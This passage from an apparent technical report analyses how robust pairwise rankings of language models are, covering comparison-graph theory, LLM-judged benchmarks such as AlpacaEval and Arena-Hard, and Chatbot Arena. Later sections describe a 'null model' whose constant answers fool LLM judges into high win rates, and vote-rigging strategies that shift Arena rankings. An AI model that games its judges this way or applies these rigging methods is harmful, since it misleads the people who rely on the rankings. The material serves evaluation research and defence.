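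Two simulations compared the plain walk with the reweighted one on 30 to 135 items. In the first, the items formed three equal blocks. Judges compared all pairs within the first block and all pairs between the first and second blocks, but none between the first and third. They compared each remaining pair with probability $2(\log n)/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. With 135 items, those in the first block had 89 opponents each and those in the third had about six. As the number of items grew, the gap of the plain walk shrank towards zero, while reweighting kept it roughly constant and produced smaller errors. In the second simulation, on uniform random graphs, reweighting also increased the gap but didn't reduce the errors.

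The first simulation shows that reweighting can help Rank Centrality on a very lopsided graph. It doesn't show that the extra comparisons did any harm, because there was no run without them.

### A bound that extra comparisons can't worsen

According to Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, neither method needs reweighting, if one accepts an additional logarithmic factor in the bound. They take any fixed, connected comparison graph with honest, independent votes. Let $\lambda$ now be the algebraic connectivity with every comparison counted. If $\lambda\ge C\kappa^2\log n$ for a large enough constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-Cn^{-10}$ the entrywise error of both plain maximum likelihood and plain Rank Centrality is at most of order

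$$\kappa\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

Neither the condition nor the bound contains the largest degree or the normalized gap. Since extra comparisons can't lower $\lambda$, they can't make the bound worse. The preprint is dated 6 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof. However, it comes with a formalization in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

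The proof concerns groups of overrated items. Suppose that maximum likelihood overrates a group of $s$ items, at most half of the total, by $a\le 1$ relative to all the others. The fitted scores make the group's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. A comparison between two members always gives the group one win, so only its $N$ comparisons with outsiders matter. Overrating the group by $a$ raises its expected wins in these comparisons by at least about $aN/\kappa$, so the group must have had at least about that many extra wins by luck.

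Luck is limited, even for the luckiest group. There are at most $n^s$ groups of size $s$, and with high probability none of them has more than about $\sqrt{N s\log n}$ lucky wins. So $a$ is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{s(\log n)/N}$. The algebraic connectivity guarantees that $N\ge\lambda s/2$, which gives

$$a \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{\lambda}}$$

Real errors don't divide the items so neatly into two levels, so Yang and Ma apply this reasoning in steps. Let $S(t)$ be the set of items whose error exceeds the median error by more than $t$. They show that raising $t$ by a suitable multiple of $\kappa\sqrt{(\log n)/\lambda}$ always removes at least three quarters of the set. With 1,000 items, the set starts with at most 500 members, then has at most 125, 31, 7, 1 and finally none. The most overrated item's error is therefore at most five such increments above the median, and the same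 argument works for underrated items. The number of steps grows like $\log n$, which explains the additional factor in the bound. The proof for Rank Centrality balances the walk's flow into and out of a group instead of counting the group's wins.

This also explains why comparisons inside a cluster can't weaken the bound. They cancel when the group is the whole cluster, and for any smaller group they only add to $N$.

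Yang and Ma compare the available guarantees when each pair's probability of being compared lies between $p$ and $q$. The table shows some of their results for a fixed number of comparisons per edge, with constants omitted. Here $\rho=q/p$ and $a_n=\sqrt{(\log n)/(np)}$, and every row also requires $np$ to be at least of order $\log n$.

| Result | Method | Error bound | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
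| Yang and colleagues | Plain maximum likelihood | $a_n$ | $np\gtrsim\rho^4(\log n)^2$ |
| Yang and colleagues | Reweighted maximum likelihood | $a_n$ | $np\gtrsim(\log n)^3$ |
| Lee and colleagues | Plain Rank Centrality | $a_n$ | $\rho$ bounded |
| Lee and colleagues | Reweighted Rank Centrality | $a_n\big(1+\sqrt n/(np)\big)$ | $np\gtrsim(n\log n)^{1/3}$ |
| Yang and Ma | Both plain methods | $a_n\log n$ | none |

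The first row shows how much uneven sampling weakened the older guarantee. With 1,000 items and some pairs ten times as likely to be compared as others, that guarantee requires about 480,000 opponents per item, which is impossible because each item has at most 999. The reweighted version requires about 330.

The "none" in the last row slightly overstates the result. The bound $a_n\log n$ falls below 1, a modest level of accuracy on the log-odds scale, only when $np$ exceeds $(\log n)^3$, which is also the density that reweighted maximum likelihood requires. So the new theorem removes the need for reweighting but doesn't give useful guarantees for much sparser graphs. Where both bounds apply, the reweighted one is smaller by a factor of $\log n$, or about 7 for 1,000 items.

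### Simulations and a replay of chatbot votes

Yang and Ma tested the effect of extra comparisons more directly by adding every missing edge among the weakest third of the items in an Erdős–Rényi graph. With 100 items and $p=0.2$, this adds roughly 420 edges to about 990. Over 300 trials at each setting, the additions reduced the median entrywise error of both plain methods and made them more likely to find the correct top items. Both did about as well on the enlarged graph as reweighted maximum likelihood.

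They also replayed real votes from LMArena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They took the 30 models with the most comparisons and set aside 20% of the votes on each pair to compute reference scores. They used the remaining votes to build two graphs from the same random starting graph, which had ten comparisons per model. They extended one by repeating comparisons within fixed groups of three models, and the other by adding random pairings across all 30. Both ended with 1,650 comparisons, 110 per model, but the median algebraic connectivity was 8.0 with local repetition and 95.0 with random pairings. Over 200 trials, both methods' estimates were closer to the reference scores with random pairings.

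The replay confirms that the choice of pairs matters even when every model has the same number of comparisons, but it can't show which measure of connectivity is right. When every item in a graph has $D$ comparisons, the algebraic connectivity is exactly $D$ times the normalized gap. Both graphs have $D=110$, so the two measures rank them in the same order (the normalized gaps are 0.07 and 0.86). The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the replay. Even if the unspecified constant in the theorem's condition were 1, the locally repeated graph would meet that condition only if the strongest model were at most 1.5 times as strong as the weakest.

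A simulation with 64 items distinguishes algebraic connectivity from the normalized gap. Yang and Ma compared a complete graph with graphs that leave out all comparisons inside two groups of 32 or inside four groups of 16. The normalized gap is 1 or almost exactly 1 for all three. With one comparison per edge, the algebraic connectivity $\lambda$ is 64 for the complete graph, 48 with four groups and 32 with two. At the same number of comparisons per edge, the errors of maximum likelihood differed between the graphs, but when plotted against $\lambda$ they fell on a single curve proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The number of comparisons per item is almost proportional to $\lambda$ here, so it could also explain the errors in this simulation. It cannot explain the replay result, because the two graphs there have equal counts, whereas algebraic connectivity fits both results.

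### When honest comparisons do make an estimate worse

Extra comparisons aren't guaranteed to improve every estimate, even when they can't worsen the error bound. For maximum likelihood with many votes, the variance of a score difference is the resistance between the two items in the weighted network, so extra comparisons can't increase it. This guarantee doesn't hold for Rank Centrality when the items differ greatly in strength.

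Suppose A and B are equally good and C beats each of them 90% of the time. Judges have compared A with B 200 times and A with C 200 times. The standard error of A's estimated lead over B is 0.141 in log-odds. The adversary then adds 200 honest comparisons between B and C. With maximum likelihood, the standard error falls to 0.130, but with Rank Centrality it rises to 0.175.

This happens because the walk spends about 82% of its time at C, and 64% of its arrivals at A come from C. How often it visits A and B therefore depends heavily on C's few losses to each, a noisy basis for comparing two weak items. Maximum likelihood gives this indirect evidence much less weight than the 200 direct votes.

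The new comparisons still improve the worst estimate, C's lead over B, whose standard error under Rank Centrality falls from 0.27 to 0.19. This is consistent with a theorem about the largest error. Yang and Ma leave the error for a particular pair to future work. Yang and colleagues had already bounded that error for maximum likelihood, using the resistance between the two items, by adapting a 2023 result of Yanxi Chen. Their bound requires extra conditions on the graph.

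Their simulation of added edges wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it added edges only among the weakest items, whereas Rank Centrality gives too much weight to comparisons involving strong ones. The items' strengths also varied by a factor of only 2.7 in the error test and 4.5 in the test of finding the top items. Reweighting by graph structure alone isn't designed to fix the problem, because the weights ignore the items' strengths. Maximum likelihood is the safer choice here.

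### Choosing pairs after seeing the results

In the semi-random model, the adversary chooses which comparisons to add without seeing any results. Yang and Ma also allow an adversary who knows the true scores and the results so far when deciding how many more times each pair is compared. The analyst sees only the combined data.

An adversary who chooses which pairs are compared can bias a ranking even if every vote is honest. Suppose that A and B are equally good and have been compared 100 times, so the random error in A's lead is about 0.2. An adversary who favours A checks the results and adds nothing if A is ahead. If A is behind, the adversary orders another 10,000 comparisons, which bring the lead back close to zero. On average, A ends up 0.08 ahead.

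The damage is limited because the adversary can only preserve lucky wins that already exist. Yang and Ma prove that if the graph of initial comparisons has algebraic connectivity $\lambda_0\ge C\kappa^2\log n$, the same error bound holds with the algebraic connectivity of the final graph. The proof limits lucky wins in the initial votes for all groups of items at once, so the limit holds for whichever group the adversary exploits after seeing the results. Given the adversary's choices, the new votes are again independent and honest, so a second limit of the same kind covers them. If the adversary stops early, the final connectivity stays low and the bound stays wide.

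This theorem and the earlier ones all assume that each new result is an honest draw from the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't cover falsified results. If an adversary falsifies a fixed share of the results across a cut, the bound still shrinks as comparisons accumulate, even though the error does not shrink.

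## Benchmarks that compare every model with one baseline

In automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an adversary cannot choose which pairs of models are compared. Every model answers the same prompts, and a language model judges each answer against a single baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The comparison graph is therefore a star like the ten-item one earlier, but with hundreds of judgements on each edge.

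### From prompts to a score

The first AlpacaEval compared models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, according to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*. In the version run by the evaluation tool EvalScope, GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers to 805 prompts and also acts as the judge. A model's score is its average win rate over the prompts. Judges tend to favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, so the score can leave out the effect of length.

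*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced leaderboard. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then rates the model's answer against the baseline's on a five-point scale. Judges often favour an answer for its position, so the judge sees each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into scores. On a star the fit adds little, because a model's lead over the baseline is the log-odds of its win rate, so scores and win rates rank the models in the same order.

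| Benchmark | Baseline | Judge | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 805 |
| Arena-Hard, first version | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | 500 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | 500 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | 250 |

The baselines for version 2 come from the result tables in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that the documentation names Gemini 2.5, with a correction for style, as the official judge, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1. Some researchers also change the baseline. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two scores both called Arena-Hard may therefore not be comparable.

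### False judgements on one edge

With 1,000 judgements on an edge, turning one win into a loss lowers a model's win rate by 0.1 percentage points. This shifts the model relative to every other model but leaves the others' relative positions unchanged. As on any star, no other comparison contradicts the false result. On the hard prompts, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* lists GPT-4.1 mini at 51.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 51.1%. If these were plain win rates, two false judgements would produce a tie. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the order of these two models is already uncertain, but 20 false judgements would shift a model by the half-width of its interval.

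Outsiders can't add votes to these benchmarks, because whoever runs the benchmark also runs the judge. But a developer controls their model's answers and can tailor them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The stored baseline answers can also contain faults, which affect every edge.

### Changes to the baseline

If a fault adds the same amount to every model's log-odds against the baseline, their order stays the same, but their win rates change by different amounts. For example, adding 0.5 raises a 50% win rate to 62% and a 90% win rate to 94%.

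An uneven shift in scores can reverse the ranking of two models even when every judgement is correct. Suppose that 100 of 500 prompts are about programming. Model A beats the baseline on 70 of these and on 200 of the others, for a win rate of 54%. Model B wins on 40 programming prompts and 220 others, for a win rate of 52%. If blanks then replace the baseline's programming answers, both models win on all 100 programming prompts, and A now has 60% and B has 64%. The judge was right to prefer any real answer to a blank one, but the scores no longer reflect A's advantage in programming.

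Replacing the baseline with another working model can have the same effect to a lesser degree, because a model's score depends on which prompts the baseline handles badly as well as on the model's own quality.

### Trying every model as the baseline

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then took each model in turn as the baseline and ranked the models using only the star of comparisons with that baseline. They measured how well each of these rankings agreed with the ranking from all pairs using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

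With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.957, which means 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order. It was also the worst baseline for the other four judges. Very weak baselines tended to do badly too, and those from the middle of the ranking did best.

An extreme baseline wastes prompts. For example, o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts reveal little about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share for any baseline. If the better of two models gets the better verdict on 55% of their informative prompts, detecting this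 with a probability of 80% takes about 1,000 prompts with o3-mini and 1,400 with o3, so 750 are too few for either baseline.

Extreme baselines also make the ranking easier to corrupt. If two models' true scores differ by 0.1 in log-odds, their win rates against an evenly matched baseline differ by 2.5 points, so 25 false judgements out of 1,000 can close the gap. If the baseline beats both about 90% of the time, the gap is 0.9 points and 9 false judgements are enough. The same applies to a baseline that has become too weak. o3-mini was a good choice for the 22 models in the study, but NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Super includes an Arena-Hard v2 score of 90.26. At that score, the baseline is about as uninformative as one that wins 90% of the time.

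A pilot run can identify poor baselines. When the share of informative prompts was estimated using only ten prompts and at least three models, the estimates correlated above 0.86 with those from the full data.

The picture is less clear when the reference is human opinion. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared each ranking with that of Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | All pairs | Average over 22 baselines | Worst and best baseline |
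|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324–0.581 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305–0.590 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200–0.495 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295–0.505 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257–0.419 |

The ranges come from the detailed results, and the paper's summary gives slightly different ones. Comparing all pairs was hardly better than using an average baseline, and for the smallest judge it was slightly worse. A full set of comparisons shows the judge's preferences more accurately, but it doesn't make the judge agree with people.

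The paper concludes that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst judges differ by 0.18 in the second column, and the best and worst baselines differ by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. But the comparison covers 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger set would normally have a wider range.

### Replacing the star with a round robin

Rankings can also depend on the baseline because the judge's preferences are inconsistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared all 190 pairs of 20 models on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order. Using each model in turn as the baseline produced 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them.

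The average win rates contained no cycles, but some were not fully consistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were tied, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. In log-odds, the three leads sum to 0.19 around the triangle instead of zero. A cycle appeared when the researchers kept only one judgement per prompt, with the answers in random order, so judging both orders seems to help prevent cycles.

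Inconsistency was more common on single prompts. In four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4–8% of prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 21–23%. Most of these cases depended on how the researchers defined a tie. When they counted only an exact 50% as a tie, the figures fell below 3% for both judges.

Random error causes some of the instability in the ranks, which Xu and colleagues suggest is due to inconsistent preferences. With only 805 prompts, even a perfectly consistent judge would rank closely matched models differently against different baselines. The study doesn't separate the two causes.

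A Bradley–Terry fit to the whole round robin agreed better with Chatbot Arena than the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking did:

| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

Spearman's correlation compares the models' rank positions. Length control alone corrected 18 pairs without any new comparisons. With length control in place, the round robin corrected four more but required ten times as many comparisons. So for these models, the judge's preference for long answers was a much bigger problem than the shape of the graph.

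Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer matches. A new model first meets a random opponent, and after each match the method refits the scores and picks the unused opponent whose score is closest to the new model's. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes five matches instead of 20. They tested the tournament only without length control, and its agreement with Chatbot Arena was almost the same as the round robin's.

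### Constant answers with high scores

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, can score above 80% on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In each benchmark, the false judgements were all on the edge between the null model and the baseline, so no other comparisons contradicted them.

A second baseline might have exposed the null model, depending on how the model's constant answer affects the judge. Suppose the null model wins 83% of the time against the usual baseline, and a second baseline is weaker by 1 in log-odds. An honest model with the same score should beat the second baseline 93% of the time. If the judge ignores what the opponent wrote, so that the null model wins 83% of the time against any opponent, the log-odds leads around the triangle formed by the null model and the two baselines sum to 1. With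 1,000 independent judgements on each edge, that is about seven standard errors from zero, and much larger than the 0.19 in the GPT-4 Turbo example.

But the trick might instead add a fixed amount to the model's log-odds against every opponent. The model would then win 83% and 93%, exactly as an honest model would, and no number of opponents would reveal the trick, because its effect is a pure gradient, which no loop detects. A different judge, or a person who read a few of the answers, would be more likely to catch it. A person would spot a constant answer immediately, but the paper warns that an adversary could use a language model to write less obvious ones.

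### What a few more comparisons would add

The star has advantages. In 2024, Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating a model on Arena-Hard at $20. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows results for 72 models on all 500 prompts. At $20 per pair, comparing each of them with the baseline would cost $1,440, and a full round robin would cost about $51,000. Adding a model leaves the existing scores unchanged, and nobody can distort the ranking by adding comparisons between chosen pairs.

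The price difference is smaller if the round robin uses fewer prompts per pair. Spreading the star's 72,000 judgements over all 2,556 pairs would give each pair 28. For evenly matched models and independent judgements, this would roughly halve the variance of a typical score difference compared with the star. But different pairs would then use different prompts, which adds noise that the star avoids.

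Splitting each model's 1,000 judgements between two baselines takes almost no extra work and allows the model's two results to be checked against each other. If false judgements shift one of the model's two edges by 0.5 in log-odds, its score moves by only about 0.25. The two results then disagree by 0.5, which is about four standard errors if the matches are even. A shift of 0.2, which takes 25 false judgements, would be only 1.6 standard errors and would probably go unnoticed.

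At least three baselines are needed to identify the false result, so that two uncorrupted edges outnumber the corrupted one. Several baselines would also reveal the missing programming answers in the earlier example, because A would lead B against the intact baselines but not against the damaged one.

When the main question is which of two models is better, extra money is best spent on comparing them directly. If both are evenly matched with the baseline and each other, 1,000 direct judgements cut the standard error of the lead from 0.089 to 0.052. Adding 500 judgements of each model against the baseline instead would cut it only to 0.073. For up to three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair and leaving out the external baseline. Three models have three pairs, so this takes no more judgements than comparing each model with a baseline, and each result can be checked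 against the other two.

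## Chatbot Arena: a few votes among many models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, has no baseline model. Visitors write a prompt, vote on two models' answers, and only then learn the models' names. The site chooses the two models, so its sampling rules determine the comparison graph.

### How the site builds its graph

Under Arena's policy of April 2026, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle (two answers and the vote on them), but new and leading models can appear more often. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% are between two public models. The rest can pair a public model with an unreleased one that a developer is testing under an alias. A model normally needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer publicly available, if a newer version exists, or if several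 developers offer cheaper and better ones.

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. The vote-removal study below uses a version of the fit that counts a tie as half a win for each model. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a difference of 1 in log-odds is about 174 points. Arena's published ranking code includes a reweighting step for models with few battles.

New models' scores are the easiest to move. With 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and flipping one vote shifts it by 0.7 points. In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Flipping about 25 of a model's 1,000 votes would also move its score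 by 17 points.

Retired models create a different weakness. They keep their old votes but get no new ones, so their ratings relative to later models depend on models that faced both. Suppose that a single long-lived model connects an older generation to a newer one, with 1,000 votes against each generation. If an adversary flips ten of that model's wins over the newer models, the newer generation rises by about 7 points relative to the older one. This mainly distorts comparisons between generations. The order of the newer models hardly changes, because they have plenty of direct votes against each other.

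### Unequal sampling and retirement

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million battles and 243 public models. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, the models shown most often from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. These are single-day peaks, so they don't show how unequal the totals were.

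They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 38 models still active form 703 of the 29,403 possible pairs, so new votes on public models were going to about 2% of the pairs. The retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models, 88% for models with downloadable weights and 89% for fully open-source ones. Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

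A simulation of 2,000 battles between seven models tested how retiring models might affect the ranking. When every pair could meet, the fit recovered the true order. When only certain pairs could meet, it misplaced four of the seven. The example is constructed, and the paper did not measure how well connected the live graph was.

A second simulation tested the effect of changes in the prompts. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so older models were judged on a different mix of tasks. In the simulation, retiring one of four models before the mix changed altered the final order of the others. No vote was false, but the fit combined results from effectively two different contests. More links between old and new models wouldn't fix this unless the old models were also tested on the new prompts.

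In its reply, Arena said that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The revised paper puts the share of the data at 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for open-source models. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly, and its 2026 policy refers to a public list of them. Outsiders still can't reconstruct the whole graph, because the site releases only a fraction of its votes. Singh and colleagues found that the released data left out battles with private models. The graph also keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions to its leaderboards on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026.

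### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set is impossible, so they used a linear estimate. For a vote between $a$ and $b$, let $y=1$ if $a$ won and $y=0$ if it lost, and let $p$ be the fitted chance that $a$ wins. Removing the vote changes the lead of $k$ over $l$ by about

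$$-(y-p)\,(e_k-e_l)^\top L_p^\dagger(e_a-e_b)$$

This is the influence of a flip from the section on small graphs, multiplied by the vote's residual $y-p$, with the sign reversed. (The formula printed in the paper has an additional factor of $p(1-p)$, which doesn't belong in this derivative.)

The method ranks all votes by this estimate, removes the most influential ones and refits the scores exactly. Any ranking change it reports is therefore certain, but it can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking, particularly when several votes have a large effect only in combination.

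| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |
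| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |

Expressing removals as a share of the dataset exaggerates the differences between rankings. MT-bench needed 46 times as many removals as Chatbot Arena, but nearly 800 times the share, because its dataset is 17 times smaller. The tennis ranking counts as robust under the study's 1% threshold even though removing six matches can change the leader, while the basketball ranking, which takes 17 removals, does not. Most votes in a large dataset involve neither of the top two models, and adding more such votes lowers the share without making the leader much harder to change.

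### Why the two votes were upsets

In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 originally ranked first. Removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, behind GPT-4-1106-preview.

A loss to an equal opponent has a residual of one half. If the model had a 95% chance of winning, the residual is 0.95, so removing the loss raises the model's score almost twice as much. Removing a direct loss to the leader can change the gap between them about as much, because it raises one model's score and lowers the other's. But GPT-4-1106-preview had more battles than any other model, so each vote moved its score less. This may be why the method selected upsets over direct losses here. For tenth place, where one vote was enough, it selected a direct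 battle between the two models concerned.

Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which clearly preferred the GPT-4 answers. That suggests the votes were unusual, but like the basketball upsets in the section on loops, they aren't necessarily mistakes. Deleting only the upsets that hurt a particular model would bias its score.

### Score gaps, judges and the graph

The flips-needed rule separates two reasons why a ranking might be fragile, which are that the gap between the two models is small and that each vote has a large influence. The evidence suggests that the small gap is the main reason.

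Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, and the top model stayed first in 77 of the runs. Randomly removing 1% of the votes typically shifts a lead by a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that survives in 77% of runs is about 0.07 standard errors, which is practically a tie. The runs that removed 0.1% of the votes imply a lead of about 0.06. On the same graph, it would take the removal of roughly 50 votes to overturn a lead of two standard errors.

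They tested the effect of the gap more directly by deleting every battle that involved GPT-4-1106-preview. Changing the leader then took 38 removals instead of two. When they also deleted the rest of the top five except the leader, it took 63. Deleting a model can only raise the resistances between the others, which tends to give each remaining vote more influence on its own pair. The leader was still harder to displace, so the larger gap must have outweighed that added influence.

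MT-bench has six models, with an average of about 1,100 votes each. StripedHyena-Nous-7B ranked 45th on Chatbot Arena, so that dataset has at least 45 models and an average of at most about 2,600 votes per model. A vote's influence depends mainly on how many votes its two models have, so votes in the two datasets probably have influence of a similar order. If MT-bench's votes were spread evenly over its 15 pairs, 92 removals would correspond to a lead of around three standard errors. Measured in standard errors, this lead is about 40 times the Chatbot Arena lead, which is close to the 46-fold difference in removals.

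Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions also make it more robust. The judges are unlikely to be the main cause, because MT-bench still takes 40 removals when a language model replaces the human experts, and replacing people with a language model on Chatbot Arena raises the number only from two to nine. The questions are harder to rule out, because better questions could widen the gaps between models.

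The study doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. MT-bench differs from Chatbot Arena in its models, prompts, judges and number of votes, as well as in which models are paired. A proper test would keep the models and judges fixed, draw samples that pair the models differently, and count the removals needed in each. Yang and Ma's replay of Arena votes varied the pairs this way, but it measured random error.

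Confidence intervals help somewhat. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, they had to remove 29 votes from Chatbot Arena to change the set of models in first place. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, which should discourage readers from treating a near tie as a meaningful lead.

### Votes on battles that exclude the target

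An attacker on Arena normally can't delete honest votes, but inserting false ones can have the same effect. Adding a few votes in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to weak models would have put GPT-4-0125-preview first, without any new votes on GPT-4-0125-preview.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated an attack that uses this effect. They added rigged votes to a copy of the historical data, which had about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, and cast none on the live site. Their attacker can't choose the pairs and must guess from the answers which models are competing. In a test with 25 models, a trained classifier guessed correctly about 79% of the time.

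The obvious strategy is to vote for the target whenever it appears. With 129 equally likely models, the target appears in about one battle in 65, or about 310 times in 20,000 battles. The other strategy, "omnipresent rigging", also uses the battles without the target. One version needs only the public scores. In a battle between two other models, the attacker in effect votes against the one whose score is closer to the target's, which pushes down the rivals just above the target.

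When the attacker knew all the models' names, 20,000 rigged battles raised the target by about 4 places on average with target-only voting and about 10 with omnipresent rigging. Omnipresent rigging gains more because it also lowers the target's rivals. In a rough calculation using the average of about 24,000 votes per model, 310 added wins against equal opponents raise the target by about 4.5 points, and 310 added losses lower each nearby rival by about the same amount, which doubles the target's gain relative to them. The rivals still fall if the site never shows the target. In a test of that case, omnipresent rigging raised the target by 5 or 6 places and target-only voting did not raise it at all.

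Votes can also affect the target's own score indirectly. If the target has often beaten another model, a false win for that model makes the target's record look better. On a densely connected graph, this effect is usually much smaller than the direct effect on a rival. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that every influential vote they removed involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

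The more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 English votes, and included votes from other users and imperfect guesses about which models were answering. Target-only voting raised the target by an average of 1.75 places, even though the attacker could always recognise it. Omnipresent rigging raised it by about 5 places with access to the historical votes and about 2.6 with only the public scores. The four targets were small, fairly low-ranked models such as Vicuna-7B, so the results don't show how hard it would be to reach first place. The results are also measured in places, and the score gap between neighbouring places can be large or only a fraction of a point.

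### Screening voters and choosing pairs

Most of Arena's known defences screen voters. Singh and colleagues list bot detection, limits on votes per internet address, checks for malicious users and removal of duplicate prompts. These measures limit how many false votes enter the graph, regardless of which models those votes compare.

Min and colleagues tested several such checks in their simulation. When the attacker voted only in the target model's battles and abstained on all others, suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the attack's gain. A statistical test that compared users with normal voters also caught some of the omnipresent rigging. But when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

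They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores too strongly. Even when the filter discarded every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, omnipresent rigging still raised the target model by 6 or 7 places. Used on all votes, this filter would do serious harm. If one model beats another 80% of the time, the filter would delete every honest win by the weaker model and leave the stronger one with a 100% record. It would probably also have deleted the two upsets from the vote-removal study.

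Random pairing also gives some protection, much as assigning voters to pairs does in the model of Datar and colleagues. An attacker on Arena can get around it by abstaining on unwanted battles, but this is slow. Showing a new model more often makes it easier to target. If it appears in 10% of battles, an attacker meets it after ten battles on average instead of 65. But honest voters also meet it more often. If malicious voters make up a fixed share of the traffic, their share of the new model's votes stays the same, and the model spends less time with so few votes that a handful can move it.

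Singh and colleagues recommend an older sampling rule that Arena's developers had proposed themselves. It chooses a pair $a$ with probability proportional to

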